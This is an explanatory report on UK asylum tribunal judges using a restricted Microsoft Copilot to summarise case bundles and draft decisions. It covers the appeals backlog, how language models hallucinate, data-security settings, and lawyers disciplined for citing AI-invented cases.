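# UK immigration judges' use of Microsoft Copilot to prepare cases and draft decisions

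## How asylum appeals are decided and why they have piled up

Judges who decide asylum appeals in the UK may use a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to prepare hearings and write decisions. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* described this in April 2026, along with warnings from AI experts and barristers that such tools are unreliable. The judges sit in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal (from here on, the First-tier Tribunal), an independent body that hears appeals against decisions of the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Their work is mostly reading, judging whether people are telling the truth, and writing, and they have far more of it than they can get through.

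### From refusal letter to written decision

The Home Office decides every asylum claim first, usually after interviewing the claimant, and explains any refusal in a letter. A man might say, for example, that police in his country detained him after a protest and will do so again if he returns. If the Home Office does not believe him and refuses his claim, he has 14 days to appeal. Many people cannot find a lawyer in that time, according to Migrants Organise's *A view from the frontline on the asylum legal aid crisis* (2026).

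If he does have a lawyer, the lawyer files the appeal on MyHMCTS, the online case system of HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the government agency that runs the courts and tribunals. If he doesn't, he fills in a simpler online form. The Home Office, now his opponent, uploads its bundle, the indexed file of documents it relies on. A legal officer, a member of tribunal staff who handles routine steps for the judges, checks the bundle before the case moves on. A March 2026 review by the Administrative Justice Council describes these steps and where they go wrong. The review is reproduced in *Review of digital reform of tribunals highlights challenges* from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), an information service for immigration lawyers.

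The man's side answers with its own bundle, which contains a witness statement, evidence about conditions in his country and perhaps a medical report. His lawyer adds a skeleton argument, a short written outline of the points in dispute and his case on each. The Home Office then reviews its refusal and can withdraw it. Any points still in dispute go into the list of issues that the judge must decide. In the annual report excerpted in EIN's *Senior President of Tribunal’s annual report highlights abuse of judges*, Judge Elena Feeney, the tribunal's acting president, writes that a Practice Direction of November 2024, a set of procedural instructions, put narrowing those issues at the centre of the process.

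At the hearing, the appellant gives evidence, often through an interpreter, and a Home Office representative questions them on it. Under official guidance, a hearing in person is preferable, particularly where the case depends on whether the judge believes the appellant. After the hearing, the judge writes a decision that allows or dismisses the appeal and gives reasons. Eastern Eye reported that judges have two weeks to do this.

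Whoever loses can ask for permission to appeal to the Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the Upper Tribunal, which looks for errors of law. It does not normally hear the facts afresh, so the First-tier judge's findings of fact usually stand. An asylum seeker cannot win there merely because the first judge disbelieved them; they have to show, for instance, that the judge ignored evidence, gave inadequate reasons or applied the wrong test.

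Much of this procedure is designed for appellants with lawyers. People who represent themselves often submit disorganised evidence. According to EIN, the judge leading reform of the system told the Council's reviewers that judges often receive several bundles one after another, with little alignment between them. Feeney adds that appeals by people without lawyers oblige judges to take a more inquisitorial role, drawing out the case with their own questions.

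### What the judge has to decide

The Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. For claims made on or after 28 June 2022, section 32 of the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 sets out how judges must assess that fear. In the 2024 case JCK (Botswana), the Upper Tribunal divided the section into five questions, which judges answer in order.

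| Question | Standard of proof |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the claimant have a characteristic, such as a political opinion, that could cause a fear of persecution for a Convention reason? | Balance of probabilities |
| 2. Does the claimant in fact fear such persecution? | Balance of probabilities |
| 3. Is there a risk of harm on return? | Reasonable degree of likelihood |
| 4. Would the state fail to protect the claimant? | Reasonable degree of likelihood |
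| 5. Is there no reasonable option of moving to a safer part of the country? | Reasonable degree of likelihood |

The balance of probabilities means more likely than not. A reasonable degree of likelihood is a lower standard, which a real chance well below 50% can meet. A claimant who fails on question 1 or 2 loses the refugee claim, however dangerous their country may be. They may still have a claim to humanitarian protection, which requires showing a real risk of serious harm.

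Before the 2022 Act, the lower standard applied to the whole refugee claim. In *MAH (Egypt) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), a case under the older law, the Court of Appeal found that the Upper Tribunal had wrongly demanded, in substance, more than a reasonable degree of likelihood. The Upper Tribunal has since called section 32 a "new paradigm". Under that section, the judge's view of the claimant's own history carries more weight, because the claimant must now prove part of that history to the higher standard.

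Judges sometimes confuse the two standards, and one wrong phrase in a paragraph of standard legal wording can be enough to overturn a decision. In a 2026 case, a First-tier judge wrote that the balance of probabilities applied to the entire claim. The Home Office conceded the mistake, and the Upper Tribunal found the decision wrong in law. Another judge explained "a reasonable degree of likelihood" as "more likely than not", which is the balance of probabilities, and the losing side challenged that wording as part of its case before the Upper Tribunal. Parties have also disputed before the Upper Tribunal which standard applies to the appellant's nationality, with the appellant arguing for the lower one and the Home Office for the higher.

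The facts are harder to decide. In the invented case, no document proves the arrest, so the judge has to compare what the man told the Home Office interviewer with what he wrote in his witness statement and what he said at the hearing, and check all three against the evidence about his country. If the interview record puts the arrest in March and the statement puts it in May, the Home Office will argue that he made it up. He may have an explanation, such as an interpreter's mistake or the effect of trauma on memory. The judge must address that explanation and reach a credibility finding, which is a reasoned conclusion on whether to believe his account. That finding may settle questions 1 and 2, and therefore the refugee claim.

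In a guide to challenging refusal letters, Pickup and Nollet, of the charity Asylum Aid, list the usual grounds for disbelieving an applicant: discrepancies between interviews, a lack of corroboration, the timing of the person's flight, late evidence, and a claim lodged only after arrival. Nearly all of these concern dates, sequences and small differences between documents.

The date of an asylum claim can determine which law applies. In one Upper Tribunal appeal, the refusal letter wrongly dated the claim to 1981. The undisputed date was 30 September 2022, which brought the case under the 2022 Act, so anyone relying on the letter alone would have applied the wrong test.

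### How large the backlog is

The First-tier Tribunal had 80,333 open asylum appeals at the end of December 2025, up from 41,987 a year earlier, according to official figures reported in *Britain's asylum appeals backlog doubles in a year under Labour* (Quinn, 2026). The April 2026 coverage was right that asylum appeals had "nearly doubled", but the 104,400 appeals it gave as the backlog is almost certainly a number of people. One appeal can cover a whole family, so the Refugee Council, a charity, multiplied the number of cases by 1.3, the average number of people per case among those awaiting a first decision, to get 104,433 people.

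On the same date, the tribunal had about 139,000 open cases of all kinds, and the number has grown since. This total is larger because the tribunal's judges also hear appeals on human rights, European free movement and the loss of citizenship.

| | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open appeals at end of quarter | 139,000 | 152,000 | 156,000 |
| Open asylum appeals at end of quarter | 80,333 | 87,450 | – |
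| Mean time to conclude an asylum appeal | 63 weeks | 67 weeks | 72 weeks |
| Share of decided asylum appeals allowed | 36% | 40% | 39% |

The newest official figures available in early December 2026, from the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), cover April to June. The next are due on 10 December. The tribunal received 22,000 appeals of all kinds, 21% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025, and closed 17,000, which was 30% more. Appeals took 65 weeks on average across all case types. The queue is still growing, but now slowly.

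Judges decided 45% of the cases closed in that quarter, about 7,500. Parties withdrew 29%, and the tribunal struck out 17% because the appellant had not paid the fee, nearly double the share a year earlier. The rest were invalid or out of time. In the same quarter of 2025, judges had decided half of the closed cases. On these figures, the number of appeals that judges decided rose by about 15%, half the increase in closed cases.

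Judges overturned the refusal of asylum in 39% of the appeals they decided, down from 46% in late 2024.

### Why the appeals piled up

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economic research institute, took the growth apart in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* Its method treats the number of asylum appeals as a product of four things:

appeals = claims × decisions per claim × refusals per decision × appeals per refusal

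Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each factor a share of the total increase. Between 2016 and 2025 the rise in asylum claims accounts for 69% of the growth in appeals, faster Home Office decision-making for 35%, and a slightly greater tendency to appeal for 6%. A lower refusal rate pulled the other way, by 11%. (The shares add up to 100 apart from rounding.)

A good part of the Home Office's asylum backlog has moved to the tribunal as the department has worked through a queue it had let grow. The number of people waiting for a first decision fell from a peak of 175,457 in June 2023 to 40,168 by June 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* (2026). The department attributes the fall to more decision-makers and higher productivity. It also resumed work on claims that the Illegal Migration Act had put on hold. Over roughly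 the same period, from June 2022 to March 2026, open asylum appeals rose from 6,319 to 87,450.

The IFS finding on refusals can mislead because it measures from 2016, when the Home Office refused a larger share of claims, and that share has risen recently. Free Movement, an immigration law website, counted 75,354 people refused in the year to September 2025 and blamed what looked like a deliberate decision to grant fewer claims. The tribunal received 57,184 asylum appeals in that year, up from 37,532. EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* reports that the grant rate had fallen to 38% by the year to June 2026, though the fall in new claims should eventually reduce the number of appeals.

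Judges' time did not keep up with the number of appeals. In the financial year 2025/26 the tribunal received 118,000 appeals and closed 57,000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for January to March, while judges' sitting days rose by 3% to 17,000. The IFS estimates that holding the backlog at its early-2021 level would have taken 35% more capacity over the following four years. That means some 5,000 extra sitting days a year, or 0.9 more cases closed per sitting day, which is a useful yardstick for any tool meant to save judges time.

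The IFS found that judges close about half as many cases per sitting day as in the early 2010s, but that rate has been roughly flat since 2018–19, so slower judges did not cause the surge. Harder cases may explain the earlier fall. About one in four hearings in 2024–25 were wasted because judges adjourned them on the day. The staff who prepare cases are also stretched, and one team of 20 told the Administrative Justice Council's reviewers that it had 19,000 tasks outstanding.

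Lawyers are also in short supply. Migrants Organise reports that legal aid firms are closing departments, restricting new cases or declining appeal work, and sees no sign that a rise in fees in December 2025 has reversed this. Some lawyers drop clients when their claims are refused, which is when they start to need a skeleton argument and an orderly bundle. Legal officers and judges then have to find the issues in the papers themselves.

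Since 12 August 2026, Parliament has generally required the tribunal to decide new appeals from people in asylum accommodation within 24 weeks (GMIAU, *The new 24-week timeframe for certain immigration and asylum appeals*, 2026), a third of the present average time. The limit also covers some people facing deportation after a conviction, and the tribunal can exceed it where meeting it is not reasonably possible. Dingley, an immigration barrister, points out that older cases fall outside the limit, so the tribunal now has two queues running at different speeds.

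### The plan to replace the judges

The government's main answer is to take these appeals away from the First-tier Tribunal and give them to a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced the idea in August 2025, and her successor Shabana Mahmood has put it into Part 1 of the *Immigration and Asylum Bill*. Most cases would go to executive adjudicators, who would need no legal background, while senior adjudicators would need at least two years' legal practice or comparable experience. Appeals on points of law would still go to the Upper Tribunal. EIN traces the role of adjudicator back to the appeals system that Parliament created in 1969.

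The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association (ILPA, 2026) sees a high risk of error if people without significant legal expertise decide cases with irreversible consequences. It also sees a risk of real or perceived bias, because the Home Office is a party to every appeal and would be involved in recruitment. The law reform charity JUSTICE predicts in its *Immigration and Asylum Bill* briefing that abolishing the tribunal will make the backlog worse.

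Mahmood replies that magistrates, parole board members and planning inspectors make weighty decisions every day without law degrees: "You don't have to be a judge to have good judgement." The Bill would require ministers to uphold adjudicators' independence and forbid ministers from trying to influence particular decisions through special access to them. In its equality impact assessment, *Immigration and Asylum Bill EIA*, the Home Office promises binding decisions equivalent to those of the present tribunal.

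Bell (2026), in *The Immigration and Asylum Bill (Part 1)*, thinks the magistrates comparison misses the main difficulty, which is whether the government can recruit and train enough non-lawyers to apply such intricate law by late 2027, when it plans to start. If it cannot, she expects their mistakes to shift the backlog to the Upper Tribunal. She also asks why ministers do not widen recruitment within the existing tribunal, where experienced judges could train the newcomers. Her answer is that the Bill would also give the Home Secretary influence over the authority. The Home Secretary would appoint its first leaders and could attach conditions to its funding, and the authority would have to consider its place in "the immigration and asylum system", whose aims the Home Secretary of the day defines. The ban on lobbying over individual cases does not address this influence.

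The UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill (Amendment Paper)* (2026) for October includes one proposal from MPs to turn the authority's "aim" of fairness into a duty and another to abolish appeals to the Upper Tribunal. The text that went to the House of Lords on 18 November 2026 contains neither change. The Bill is not yet law, and for now judges still hear the appeals.

### Language models and hallucination

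Copilot runs on a large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train the model on a vast body of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it gives a high probability to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. Further training on examples of good answers teaches it to follow instructions. Given a witness statement and a request to summarise it, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. This process does not check the summary against the witness statement unless someone builds in a separate check.

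A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no source. It happens because a model produces likely continuations of text, which are usually but not always true. The best-known examples are nonexistent court cases with plausible names and citations. When the model is given the documents, errors are rarer and tend to be smaller, such as a date attached to the wrong event, a missing "not", or a cousin described as a brother. Newer models also make fewer errors than older ones. The errors that remain are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as the correct sentences around them. In the invented asylum case, a summary that gave May as the month of the arrest in both the interview and the statement would hide the discrepancy on which the Home Office relies. If the two documents had agreed, a summary with one wrong month would create a discrepancy that the man had to explain.

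## What judges were given: the April 2026 report and the restricted Copilot

Training materials encourage immigration judges to use Copilot on the very papers in which a wrong month can matter, as Eastern Eye reported in April 2026. Before a hearing, a judge can ask the tool for:

- an outline of the case
- an index of each side's bundle
- a summary of the bundles that organises the evidence and puts events in a timeline
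- a list of issues, which the tool can also use to fill in a decision template

After the hearing, the judge can have Copilot compare the decision with summaries of the evidence and submissions, comment on how fully the decision deals with them, and point out omissions. The instructions forbid judges to use AI for analysis and leave them solely responsible for the decision. But the permitted tasks are hard to separate from analysis, because listing the issues requires working out what the parties disagree about, and spotting an omission requires some view of which evidence needed an answer.

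Lord Justice Dingemans, who leads the tribunals' judges as Senior President of Tribunals, explained the process in a training video. According to Eastern Eye's paraphrase, he showed how judges could use the AI and its "decision-making tree" to generate summaries of findings on anonymity, background, witness statements and arguments. The judge then arrives at the hearing with the summaries already prepared. The word "findings" is puzzling, because a judge makes findings after hearing the evidence. Dingemans probably meant a summary of what each side says. If he meant findings in the legal sense, the tool would be drafting conclusions before the appellant had spoken, which the ban on analysis should rule out. The video does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check his exact words.

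The objections are even harder to assess because Eastern Eye neither names nor quotes the AI experts and barristers who made them. It reports their shared view that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring for errors before the justice system adopts them widely. Their warning, which appeared after the judges had been trained, could rest on tests of Copilot with asylum bundles or on the general record of language models. Such tests would be much stronger evidence about this tribunal than the general record.

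A part-time judge made a more specific complaint in a comment that the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg published in *Judging AI*. The judge, who does not identify their court, finds the secure Copilot "not very adept" and attributes this to the limits on what it can access. The judge says it is worse than the big commercial models at finding sources of law, for instance, but still thinks it is useful for some things. The judge has also asked language models for feedback on the tone, consistency and readability of published judgments.

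### One tool or several

In a statement published by Eastern Eye, HMCTS described a much narrower role for the tool than the training materials do. It said the tool focuses on transcribing decisions dictated by judges, and that the AI does not contribute to analysing or balancing the evidence or arguments. It also said the tool's development followed the Ministry of Justice's principles for responsible AI.

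Typing up a dictated decision is a different task from summarising a bundle, because a judge who dictates has already reached a conclusion, while one who asks for a summary may not yet have read the papers. HMCTS and the training materials were probably describing different tools. If they were describing the same tool, one of the two descriptions leaves out most of what it does.

The Ministry of Justice has a separate transcription tool. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* describes software that transcribes oral decisions, evidence and arguments in real time and turns them into structured case notes and hearing documents. The ministry has piloted it in "the Immigration and Asylum Chamber", though the description does not specify whether that means the First-tier Tribunal, the Upper Tribunal or both. Justice Transcribe fits the HMCTS statement better than Copilot does, both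 because it transcribes and because HMCTS referred to the principles behind the tool's development, whereas Microsoft developed Copilot.

David Lammy, the Justice Secretary, also seems to have been referring to the transcription tool. He announced in February 2026 that the judiciary was testing transcription and that some immigration judges were using it to write notes and remarks.

In a 2026 lecture reported by Rozenberg, Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge who has led the judiciary's work on AI, described using secure Copilot to check his judgments. He also mentioned a form of Copilot, available to "leadership judges like me", that finds things in emails and files. Rozenberg adds that all judges in England and Wales have a secure Copilot, and that HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice have developed a separate secure system, which he does not name.

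| Tool | Who has it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | All judges, through their official accounts | Answers requests about text that the judge types in or uploads |
| A fuller form of Copilot | Leadership judges | Also searches the judge's emails and files |
| Justice Transcribe | Judges in a pilot | Transcribes speech and produces notes, summaries and hearing documents |
| The separate secure system | Not public | Not public; it may be Justice Transcribe |

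Dingemans's decision-making tree does not obviously belong to any of these. An ordinary chat assistant has no such tree. Someone could have written a fixed series of prompts for judges to work through, built a preset version of Copilot with the tribunal's headings, or put the tree in the separate system. It is not clear from public sources which of these happened. The difference matters because with a preset, whoever wrote the instructions decided in advance what every summary should include, whereas in an open chat each judge decides.

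The HMCTS assurance is therefore less useful than it sounds. If it concerned Justice Transcribe, it did not cover the bundle summaries and lists of issues that Copilot produces, and if it concerned Copilot, it is hard to reconcile with the training materials. It is narrow even as a description of Justice Transcribe, which the Justice AI Unit says handles evidence and arguments as well as decisions.

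Transcription can introduce errors at two stages. A speech recognition model converts sound into words, and can turn "fifteen" into "fifty" or get the name of a village wrong. A language model can then reorganise the words into notes, and can leave out a qualification. A judge who has just dictated a decision is well placed to notice these errors. Testimony is harder to check, particularly when an appellant speaks through an interpreter and the judge comes back to the notes days later. The Justice AI Unit presents the end of manual note-taking as a benefit because judges can pay attention to the people in front of them. But it also removes an independent record against which to check a transcript, so the judge has to rely on the audio or memory.

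### How Copilot reached the judges

The judiciary issued its first guidance on AI in December 2023 and replaced it on 14 April 2025. The new version introduced Copilot Chat, which had arrived in a "conventional update" to all judicial devices, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. Judges use Copilot Chat while logged in to eJudiciary, their official account system. The Judicial College, which trains judges, wrote a guide to the tool.

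The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Cross-jurisdictional materials*, an official page for immigration judges, lists the April 2025 guidance for both the First-tier and the Upper Tribunal. The same guidance therefore covers Upper Tribunal judges, who review First-tier decisions for errors of law. According to EIN's excerpts from the tribunals' annual report for 2025, Upper Tribunal judges have also been sitting regularly in the First-tier Tribunal to help with the caseload.

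Some judges began to talk about using the tool that year. In Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, a tax judge named McNall said he had "grasped the nettle" and used AI for the first time, through the Copilot Chat tool available on eJudiciary. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, Birss, then in the Court of Appeal, said he uploads his finished judgments and asks the tool to find inconsistencies. He said a clerk could do the same, but the tool takes seconds.

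Under its Programme for Change, the immigration tribunal was already trying to organise preparation, hearings and written decisions around the issues in dispute, with an online toolkit of guidance for judges. The immigration chapters that EIN reproduced from the 2025 annual report describe the programme at some length and do not mention AI. But the programme helps explain the tasks in the later training materials, because a decision with standard headings and a numbered list of issues is much easier for a language model to draft than a free-form essay.

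By February 2026, senior figures were speaking more boldly about AI. Lammy had made his announcement on transcription, and Eastern Eye reported that Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice, had suggested that people might one day prefer justice from machines because it would be far quicker and cheaper. At a conference that Rozenberg covered, Lord Briggs of the Supreme Court disagreed, at least for anything beyond the most minor cases. Nobody has proposed that Copilot should decide asylum appeals.

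In April 2026, the month of the Eastern Eye report, HMCTS (2026) summarised its plan for adopting AI. It said it was "exploring" transcription support, case summarisation, AI search and anonymisation. It promised to "start small and build" and said AI would not replace people or judicial decisions.

That cautious language seems inconsistent with training materials that already encouraged judges to summarise bundles. One explanation is that HMCTS, which administers the courts, was writing about its own projects. The judiciary is independent and issues its own guidance on how judges work. Even so, a single update had put Copilot Chat on every judge's device a year before HMCTS described case summarisation as something it was still exploring.

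The most recent official account is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026, which covers training, pilots and governance across the courts. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, says the pilots examined summarisation, transcription, redaction, plain writing, administrative work, chronologies and "document analysis". People use the word "analysis" loosely, as immigration judges may not use AI for analysis even though the judiciary has piloted it for "document analysis".

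### How a document reaches the model

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. Copilot Chat is the basic assistant for organisations that subscribe to Microsoft's office software. It works from what the user types or uploads and, if the organisation allows it, from web searches. A more expensive licence connects the assistant to the user's emails, calendar and stored files. This matches Birss's description of the version for leadership judges. The "restricted version" in the April report is probably Copilot Chat on an eJudiciary account, with some features turned off and perhaps some instructions added.

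A language model has no access to a case until software supplies it with text. If the judge in the invented appeal uploads the Home Office interview record and the man's witness statement, the software first extracts the words. This is simple with a typed document, but a scan usually needs optical character recognition, which converts pictures of letters into text and sometimes misreads them. A faint "3" in a date can reach the model as an "8".

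The software then divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It joins them to the judge's request, any earlier messages in the conversation and a set of standing instructions from Microsoft or its customer. Together these make up the context, the text from which the model works. Each new token of the answer comes from a probability distribution of this form:

P(next token | standing instructions, documents, request, answer so far)

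The bar means "given". The uploaded documents affect the answer because they change these probabilities. If the witness statement puts the arrest in May, "May" becomes a far more likely continuation. But the probabilities also depend on what the model learned in training. If most accounts of detention in a certain country mention beatings, a summary can include a beating that this man never alleged.

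Uploading a document does not retrain the model or change its numerical weights. The man's statement is normally no longer in the model's context once the judge starts a new conversation.

The context has a maximum length. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 600 pages of evidence at 400 words a page come to about 320,000 tokens. Only some current models accept that much at once, and a product may set a lower limit than the model's own. When a file is too long, the software may cut it short, summarise it in pieces and merge the summaries, or search it for passages that resemble the request and pass only those to the model.

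Searching works well for narrow questions but less well for a whole case. If the judge asks about the man's arrest, the search might find the right pages of the interview and the statement but miss a line in the medical report that dates his scars, because that line does not mention an arrest. No public description of the judges' Copilot gives its length limit or explains how it handles a bundle over that limit.

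### What the security settings protect

Rose reports that judges may use only approved AI tools, which the October 2026 position statement requires to have UK data residency, enterprise data protection and disabled web access. "Enterprise data protection" is Microsoft's own term, so the list was probably written with Copilot in mind. These requirements date from October, however, and do not prove how the judges' tool was configured in April.

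All three settings concern where information goes. This is serious in an asylum case because the papers may describe torture or name relatives still living in the country the appellant fled.

UK data residency means that Microsoft stores the data in the UK. This keeps stored case papers out of foreign data centres and makes it simpler to apply British data protection law to them. Residency alone covers only storage, so the model can run on computers elsewhere unless the contract also covers processing. American courts can still order a US company to hand over data it controls abroad, including data stored in the UK.

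Under enterprise data protection, Microsoft promises by contract to handle prompts, files and answers on the customer's behalf and not to use them to train its general models. Without this protection, an appellant's story could become training material, with a small chance that a later model would reproduce parts of it for a stranger. These promises do not protect the data if someone steals a judge's password, or stop the judge's own organisation from keeping records of the conversations.

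With web access on, Copilot can turn a request into search terms and send them to a search engine. A search for an activist's name and the date of his arrest could reveal a lot about a confidential appeal. Disabling web access prevents this. It also stops Copilot from retrieving web pages for its answers, which matters for fairness because the parties must have a chance to respond to the material a judge relies on. Copilot's answers can still draw on web content from the model's training data.

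Public chatbots offer weaker protection. The April 2025 guidance advised judges to turn off chat history in them, so that the company would not train its models on the conversations and would delete them after 30 days, according to Artificial Lawyer's *UK Courts Roll Out Microsoft Copilot For Judges, Update GenAI Rules* (2025). The guidance also told judges not to put private information into such tools. By contrast, Local Government Lawyer quotes the judiciary as saying that data entered into Copilot "remains secure and private" for anyone logged in to eJudiciary.

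The Upper Tribunal draws the same distinction for lawyers. The law firm Slaughter and May notes a 2026 case in which the tribunal held that uploading confidential documents to an "open source" AI tool waives legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer secret. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that Upper Tribunal Judge Lindsley named Microsoft Copilot as a "closed source" tool that can summarise documents without putting them in the public domain.

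The judges' vocabulary is a little misleading, since ChatGPT's code is not open to the public either. The contract behind the account is what protects the information. Microsoft offers a free consumer Copilot on different terms from the one it sells to organisations, so a judge who used the consumer version on a personal laptop would not have the same contractual protections.

### Why a secure tool can still be wrong

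Lindsley's remark was about confidentiality, and she made it in a ruling on lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. Secure tools can produce such citations too. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) lists possible causes of hallucination in its guidance: too little training data, biases in that data, mistaken assumptions by the model and the model's statistical nature. Storing the file in the UK and promising not to train on it change none of these. The summary could still give the date of the man's arrest as May instead of March, even if the file stays confidential.

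The judiciary's April 2025 guidance warned that even the best prompts can produce information that is "inaccurate, incomplete, misleading, or biased", as Artificial Lawyer reported. It also warned, according to the Law Gazette, that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement may be out of date. But the judiciary said that all the guidance also applied to Copilot Chat, the tool it gave judges.

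Disabling web access may even make Copilot worse on points of law. Without a search, a model has to answer from its training data unless the judge supplies the source, and the guidance noted that models' answers about the law often rely heavily on American material. In asylum law, a model was probably also trained on far more text about the single lower standard of proof that applied before the 2022 Act than about the split standard that applies now. If a judge asks which standard applies and uploads nothing, Copilot could give an answer based on the old law.

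This is a reason for judges to supply the statute and the leading case themselves, but a weak reason to turn web search back on, because searches bring in their own errors and material the parties have not seen. Still, keeping web search off, the setting that best protects a confidential file, also removes one way of catching a legal mistake.

Birss says in Law360 that the tool is not always correct, but he finds it extremely helpful. He uses it when he has just written the judgment, so he can recognise a bad suggestion and ignore it. An immigration judge who reads Copilot's summary before opening the bundle knows much less about what the summary should contain.

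### What has not been published

HMCTS and the judiciary do not appear to have named the model behind the judges' Copilot. Microsoft has replaced the models in its Copilot products several times, usually with better ones, but a newer model can still do worse at a particular task. A 2025 test of how well Copilot summarised asylum bundles would be weak evidence about the tool in late 2026 unless someone had repeated it. Rose says the judiciary's pilots tested how reliable AI tools are and how much human checking they need, but reports no results. The Justice AI Unit claims its transcription pilot reduced administrative work and sped up the preparation of decisions, but gives no figures for either and no error rate.

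There is also no public count of the immigration judges who use Copilot, the appeals in which they have used it or the tasks they give it. Every judge has access, but some may use it to summarise every bundle while others may never have opened it. The training materials show what judges are allowed to do and what the tribunal's leaders would like them to do, but actual use could be well below that.

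Usage figures may well exist, because business versions of Copilot allow administrators to log prompts and answers. Whether anyone does so for judges is not public, and judicial independence would be a good reason to be careful about who could read the logs. Errors are harder to count. A log can show that Copilot wrote "May", but someone has to check the interview record to find that it should have written "March". If a judge corrects the date without reporting it, nobody counts the mistake, and no public document indicates that the tribunal asks judges to report such corrections.

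Norway's Immigration Appeals Board has been more open about its trial of the same product. According to the European Union Agency for Asylum's *UNE pilots 'The AI Lab' project to explore responsible AI*, the board limited its pilot of Copilot Chat to at most 20 experienced case officers and certain types of case. The officers use it for selected preparatory tasks, such as writing the background section of a draft decision, and handle the rest of the case in the usual way. The board mapped the risks, trained the staff and set up routines before the pilot began.

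## AI-written material already in the case file

Some errors in a Copilot summary come from the documents the judge uploads, where another language model may have introduced them. In the hypothetical appeal, the judge would upload both sides' bundles, including letters from people who know the man, and his lawyer's skeleton argument. A friend may have used ChatGPT to translate a letter, and the lawyer may have used it to find cases that supported the appeal. Copilot receives all of this as text, usually with nothing to show which parts a language model wrote.

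A summary can match the documents and still be false if the documents are wrong. If the skeleton argument cites a Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist, a summary can accurately report that the appellant relies on it, and a judge who checks the summary against the bundle will find no discrepancy. A shorter summary can do more damage, because it may drop "the appellant argues that" and present the invented rule as the law.

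### Invented cases in legal arguments

In March 2025 the barrister Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman used ChatGPT to draft grounds of appeal, the document that lists the alleged errors in a decision. He argued that the decision-maker had given too much weight to delay, and cited *Y (China)*, a supposed Court of Appeal judgment from 2010 that does not exist. A First-tier judge gave permission to appeal, partly on the point about delay. In the Upper Tribunal's *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025), Judge Lindsley wrote at one point that the citation may have swayed the First-tier judge and at another that it contributed to the grant of permission.

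The citation number belonged to a real case, *YH (Iraq)*, which was about something else. At a hearing in June 2025, Upper Tribunal Judge Blundell asked Rahman to show him the relevant paragraph of *Y (China)*. Rahman could not, and suggested other cases instead. The panel gave him a copy of *Ayinde*, a High Court ruling on lawyers who cite fictitious cases, and let him think over lunch. He then told them that ChatGPT had confirmed *Y (China)* and named the three judges who decided it. The Upper Tribunal found that he had tried to mislead it and referred him to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. It did not involve the police, because he had not known that ChatGPT could make up cases.

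A different barrister with the same surname later represented two asylum seekers who said the MS-13 gang had threatened them. The Independent reported that one of the authorities cited in support of his case had been wrongly produced by ChatGPT before. Seeing the same case in two sets of papers is therefore no evidence that it exists.

The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the ruling in which Lindsley contrasted Copilot with ChatGPT, dealt with two more firms. At the first, an adviser, Tahir Mohammed, cited *Horleston*, a nonexistent asylum case, under the number of a real case about equal pay. He initially denied using AI, but after going through his browsing history he could find no other explanation and guessed that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search. When the tribunal asked Google's AI about *Horleston* in slightly different ways, it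 listed different sets of judges, all of whom could plausibly have been in the Court of Appeal at the time. The tribunal did not refer Mohammed to his regulators because he had already reported himself.

In the second case, a Pakistani student, Fiza Munir, sought judicial review, a challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision. Her solicitors' grounds cited four authorities that Blundell could not find as described. He recognised one because he had decided the real case himself. The citation gave the right name but the wrong court, number and legal point. The solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, had left the drafting to his brother and not checked it. Rasheed first blamed an outdated template, blogs and personal notes but, according to the judgment, later accepted that AI had generated the false citations. The tribunal referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and remarked that it made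 little difference whether a trainee or ChatGPT had inserted the errors.

A judge's Copilot processes a false citation the same way whoever wrote it. The risk is greatest with skeleton arguments, because a tool that drafts the list of issues will probably draw heavily on them. Rose (2026) reports in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* that two people at Sarker Solicitors in London referred themselves to their regulator for using AI to write both grounds of appeal and a skeleton argument.

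The Upper Tribunal has changed its judicial review form in response, so that a legal representative must confirm that every authority exists, can be found under its citation and supports the point made. The judges said other forms would change too. The requirement should catch careless lawyers, or at least make them easier to discipline, but it does not apply to appellants who have no lawyer.

### Translated letters and forged certificates

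Evidence differs from legal argument because there can be a good reason for using AI to prepare it. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a First-tier asylum appeal from October 2026. A witness, YR, had written in a letter that he knew the appellant from political activity in Egypt and that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. He told the judge that someone had helped him write the letter and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed an odd sentence at the end, an offer to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or give it "more neutral wording".

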